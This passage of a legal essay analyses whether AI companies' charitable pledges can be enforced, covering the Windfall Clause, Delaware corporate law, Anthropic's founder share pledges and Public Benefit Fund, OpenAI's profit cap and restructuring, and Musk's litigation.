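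O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the board made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him $5.3 billion would have been absurd for a company worth $100 million, but the options were worth far less when granted. The comparison works well for timing, because both promises become expensive only if the company does extremely well. It works less well for what the company receives, since options give an executive a direct reason to raise the share price, while the benefits of goodwill are harder to trace.

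To estimate the expected cost, O’Keefe and colleagues assume that the firm pays $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards, and they reduce each payment by 10% for every year after 2019. The total is $488.12 billion × 0.9^41 ÷ 0.1, or $64.9 billion. They then suppose that the firm has a 1% chance of earning such profits, which brings the expected cost down to $649 million. (The more usual method divides by 1.1 for each year and gives about $1.1 billion.)

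The table applies their formula to a firm whose windfall is closer and more likely, with the same annual payment.

| Chance of a windfall | Years until the first payment | Cost today if it happens | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $64.9 billion | $649 million |
| 1% | 10 | $1.7 trillion | $17 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $1.7 trillion | $170 billion |

The expected cost in the last row is about 260 times the original estimate and exceeds Alphabet's entire pre-tax profit for 2025. Because that cost covers all future years, it is fairer to convert it to a steady annual gift of equal value, about $17 billion. That is slightly more than a tenth of Alphabet's 2025 profit, so even a company of that size would be near the guideline, and a smaller AI developer would be far above it. The defence that the Clause is cheap is strongest for a firm that signs while its prospects are poor.

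The business judgment rule also requires the directors to be disinterested. Ofer studied 300 large American companies whose giving was publicly visible between 2014 and 2019, and found that half had donated to nonprofits connected to their own directors. In about half of those cases, the company began giving only after the director connected it to the nonprofit. Delaware courts have doubted the independence of managers employed by a nonprofit that receives the company's money, but not of those who only sit on its board. A signatory's directors should therefore not take jobs with the distributor. In March 2025, Delaware amended its corporation statute so that approval by disinterested directors protects more conflicted transactions from challenge.

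Shareholders would also have to sue early. Delaware courts usually allow about three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, counted from the original decision. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), shareholders challenged a ten-year shipping contract four years after the company signed it. They argued that each new payment was a new wrong, but the court held that payments due under a contract are "legal obligations, not wrongs". If a firm signed the Clause in 2027, a shareholder who first objected in 2060 would probably be decades too late. Courts can make exceptions in unusual circumstances, and a shareholder would certainly argue that a windfall qualifies.

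A shareholder who overcame all this would want an injunction to stop the payment. The court would have to weigh the harm to everyone involved, and Delaware judges are reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent party. In a 2012 case about the sale of the energy company El Paso, the judge thought the shareholders would probably prove their claim, but he refused to rewrite the deal to the buyer's disadvantage. The court in the *Revlon* takeover case blocked a bidder's contractual rights, but it had evidence that the bidder had helped to shut out a rival. A distributor that had dealt honestly with the firm would look more like the buyer of El Paso than the bidder in *Revlon*.

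These defences assume that the distributor has a contractual right to the money. If the Clause were not binding, a board that chose to pay in 2060 would be making a new gift of $488 billion. A court would judge the gift's cost as of that year, and shareholders would have a new three-year period in which to sue. If section 90 entitled the distributor only to its $5 million of expenses, shareholders could likewise argue that anything paid above that sum was a gift.

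## How the doctrine applies to the pledges AI firms have made

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. Companies and their founders have instead made other pledges, mostly in shares. The largest come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

The table values each pledge at $87.64 a share, the closing price on November 23. The figures are based on share counts and estimates reported in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) and on the founders' shareholdings given in Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026).

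| Pledge | Who made it | Value | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the founders' shares | Seven co-founders | $118 billion | Undecided |
| Public Benefit Fund | The company | $74 billion | A subsidiary of the company |
| Employees' shares | About half the staff | $21 billion | Charitable vehicles such as donor-advised funds |
| Match for employees' shares | The company | $49 billion | Charitable vehicles such as donor-advised funds |
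| Grants in the Bay Area | The company | $50 million | San Francisco Foundation |

Anthropic would owe nothing for 2026 under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets. A company filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. A pledge of shares can pay out much earlier than the Clause would, because shares have value long before a company makes a profit. Such a pledge also uses no cash, which leaves more for the company's other commitments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing. Of its contractual commitments, $70.7 billion falls due within a year.

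### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the founders' pledge in an essay in January 2026, and the company repeated it in the share-offering document it filed in October. But in that document Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The timing, amounts and recipients are undecided.

That wording defeats a claim under section 90 on the first element, a promise, because a person who keeps the right to withdraw for any reason has made no commitment. Subsection (2) would not help, even in Iowa, because it still requires a promise. The wording also weakens the claim on the second element, since the founders could hardly expect a charity to hire staff in reliance on a pledge they had publicly called revocable.

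A claimant might point to the January essay instead and argue that the disclaimer came too late. In principle, a disclaimer can't undo a promise that someone has already relied on. But the claimant would need to have acted on the essay before October, and to explain why a pledge that named no charity entitled it to the money. By contrast, the telephone company's letter in *Salsbury*, the Iowa case, named the college, the sum and the years of payment. Any claim would also be against the founders personally, because the company did not promise to give away their shares.

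The founders have practical reasons to keep the pledge loose. They may have to wait up to a year after the offering to sell most of their shares, and the price moved by more than $30 in the first three trading sessions, so a fixed dollar amount could turn out to be more than 80% of their holdings. A fixed list of charities might look badly chosen if AI changes the economy as much as they expect. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in the filing, so the company had reason not to overstate what the founders had agreed to.

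The wording is at least clearer than the pledge forms that Drennan criticised. The founders would also not lose control by keeping their word. Under the arrangement that Sataua describes, a founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the offering and still help decide how to vote the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Canelakes reports that, according to the October filing, Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares.

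A completed gift would not need promissory estoppel, but the Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. If the shopkeeper from the first section moved $20,000 into a separate account marked "food bank" but kept the account in her own name, she would show she was serious, but the food bank would own none of the money. Unlike her account, the Fund is a separate legal entity, so the transfer has some legal effect. But its owner can usually change its purpose, or dissolve it and take back what it holds, unless its governing agreement prevents this. Anthropic has said it will disclose more about the Fund's governance in the coming months. If the governing agreement contains an irrevocable restriction that an outsider is entitled to enforce, that would matter far more than anything in section 90.

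Until then, it's hard to find a plaintiff. The Fund received the promise, but Anthropic controls the Fund and would not have it sue. A charity that hoped for a grant would have to invoke section 90's reference to third persons and show that it relied on the promise. The company has announced no timetable for distributions. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand but aren't counting on immediate money. Their caution is sensible, but it leaves them without the reliance a court would look for.

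Anthropic also says that its board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. This part most resembles a Windfall Clause, because the share given away would grow with the company's success. The reported baseline is the offering price of $83, so the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share. On the June share count, 2% of the company would then be worth about $42 billion. But the addition is at the board's discretion, so a board that added nothing would break no promise.

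Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to specific populations. It gives the example of job losses. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, but it thinks the pace of AI progress may call for bolder measures. A charity might struggle to pay every worker in an affected industry, because American charities must generally serve a charitable purpose such as relieving hardship, and some of those workers would be well off.

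The argument supports flexibility about who receives the money, but it isn't a reason for Anthropic to keep the power to take the shares back. A company could give the shares irrevocably to an independent entity and let it choose between grants and direct payments.

### The pledges with identifiable recipients

Two less prominent pledges would be easier to enforce in court. One is Anthropic's promise to match the shares its employees pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Suppose an employee irrevocably gives 1,000 shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, because the company has promised to add 3,000. If the company then refused, she could point to a definite promise and an act she could not reverse. A court might not need estoppel, because if the match were part of her terms of employment,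 her work would be consideration for it.

The remedy would also be easier to justify, because the missing 3,000 shares are worth only three times what the employee gave up. The plan's terms might still let Anthropic end the match for future pledges, but ending it after an employee had made her gift would be much harder to defend.

The other is the $50 million pledge for Bay Area nonprofits, which runs through 2027 and goes to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. Like the old college and hospital pledges, it names a charity, a sum and a period for payment. If the foundation has promised grants expecting later instalments, that would be the kind of reliance California courts look for. Any money Anthropic has already paid in belongs to the foundation. These pledges are easier to enforce because someone other than Anthropic has a definite claim to the money, and the smaller one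 is worth less than a thousandth of the Public Benefit Fund.

### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest thing to a Windfall Clause that an AI company has adopted was OpenAI's limit on its investors' profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a subsidiary to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment returned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

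Investors agreed to OpenAI's cap on their returns in exchange for their stakes, so the cap was part of an ordinary contract and did not depend on promissory estoppel. But the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and they did not need the consent of people who merely hoped to benefit from the excess profits. In October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

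In the example above, the investor could now keep the full $5 billion. In return, the foundation already owns a large stake that pays off even if OpenAI never comes near the old cap. A charity unsure whether a windfall will ever arrive might reasonably prefer this exchange. The public loses most in the extreme case that the Windfall Clause was written for, when nearly all the value would have been above the cap.

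Even if a Windfall Clause were a binding contract, the distributor could agree to weaken it, just as OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the cap. The risk would be greater if the firm had influence over the distributor's board. The Clause would therefore need a distributor that is independent of the firm, and preferably a term requiring an outsider's consent to any amendment.

OpenAI's more recent statements add little that a court could enforce. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026) that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were sketching ways to share their wealth and called doing so imperative, but a plan still in outline is not a promise. OpenAI's charter contains the stronger sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which Lévesque quotes at the start of her report. A fiduciary duty is normally among the strictest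 duties the law imposes, but humanity as a whole can't sue for a breach of it.

### Musk's claim against OpenAI

Elon Musk pleaded promissory estoppel, alongside breach of contract, when he sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars. He argued that its leaders had promised to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit and that he had donated because of that promise.

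Musk's claim against OpenAI reversed the usual charity case, because a donor was suing over promises made on the charity's side. Reliance was easier to allege, since Musk had actually given money. The promise was harder to establish, because Musk's lawyers drew what they called a "Founding Agreement" largely from emails and OpenAI's founding documents, and OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before the judge had ruled on whether it could proceed, so it produced no decision on section 90.

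Musk sued again in federal court that August, and the dispute came to centre on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, an arrangement that legally commits property to a charitable purpose. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because she considered the evidence for a trust too evenly balanced. A jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. A verdict sets no precedent for other pledges, but the litigation shows how expensive it can be to prove a promise from correspondence, even for a plaintiff who gave money and could afford years of lawyers. A distributor with a signed Clause would not need to rely on correspondence to prove the promise.

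### Who can sue when a pledge names nobody

If a charity holds money for the public, the state attorney general can usually sue to protect that money. Ordinary members of the public can't, and courts have often refused to let donors sue either. California law also lets the attorney general authorise a private person to sue on the public's behalf.

Attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because its nonprofit already controlled the business and held charitable assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let the 2025 restructuring go ahead. They would have less leverage over Anthropic, because the founders' pledge has not yet given any charity a right to anything and the Public Benefit Fund is a subsidiary of a business. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, reports that Anthropic describes the Fund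 as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. The comparison is poor for enforcement, because OpenAI's foundation is a charity that answers to public officials.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, and Delaware law lets their shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. In a listed company, a group holding shares worth $2 million can bring the case. At $87.64 a share, that is about 22,800 Anthropic shares, which is a low threshold. But the court would decide whether the directors had weighed the public benefit properly, not whether they had kept a particular pledge, and most shareholders don't want the company to give away more. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

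A public benefit charter would help directors defend a large donation against shareholders, but it does not oblige them to make one. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. When Musk offered far more than the company was worth, its directors could not refuse merely because they thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that constraint. Experts also told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society.

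Anthropic's main internal safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Existing trustees choose new ones, so shareholders cannot vote in trustees who oppose giving. Directors chosen by the trust may be more willing than most to add shares to the Fund, and the trustees could replace directors who refused. The trust is probably more likely than any lawsuit to secure the 2% additions, though this depends on the trustees' judgment and on the trust keeping its powers.

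Critics doubt that such arrangements hold up when a lot of money is at stake. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, covers a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter that compares AI companies with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. By Gioino's count, only three for-profit companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One of those arrangements failed outright and another had already been through a crisis. Lévesque compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which keeps the companies dependent on investors whatever their legal form. Three companies are a small sample, and Anthropic's transfer of 5% of its shares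 is some evidence the other way, though Anthropic has not yet had to give up anything it badly needed for the business.

If no one else could sue to enforce a pledge, a contract can give someone that right. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that charities give outside monitors, which he called "contract plaintiffs", a contractual right to sue them if they stray from their purposes. An AI company could similarly give an independent organisation the right to inspect its accounts and sue if the company does not pay what it pledged. The monitor would need its own secure funding and a contract that the company could not cancel alone. The pledge could then leave its eventual recipients open, as Anthropic wants, and the monitor could still enforce it.
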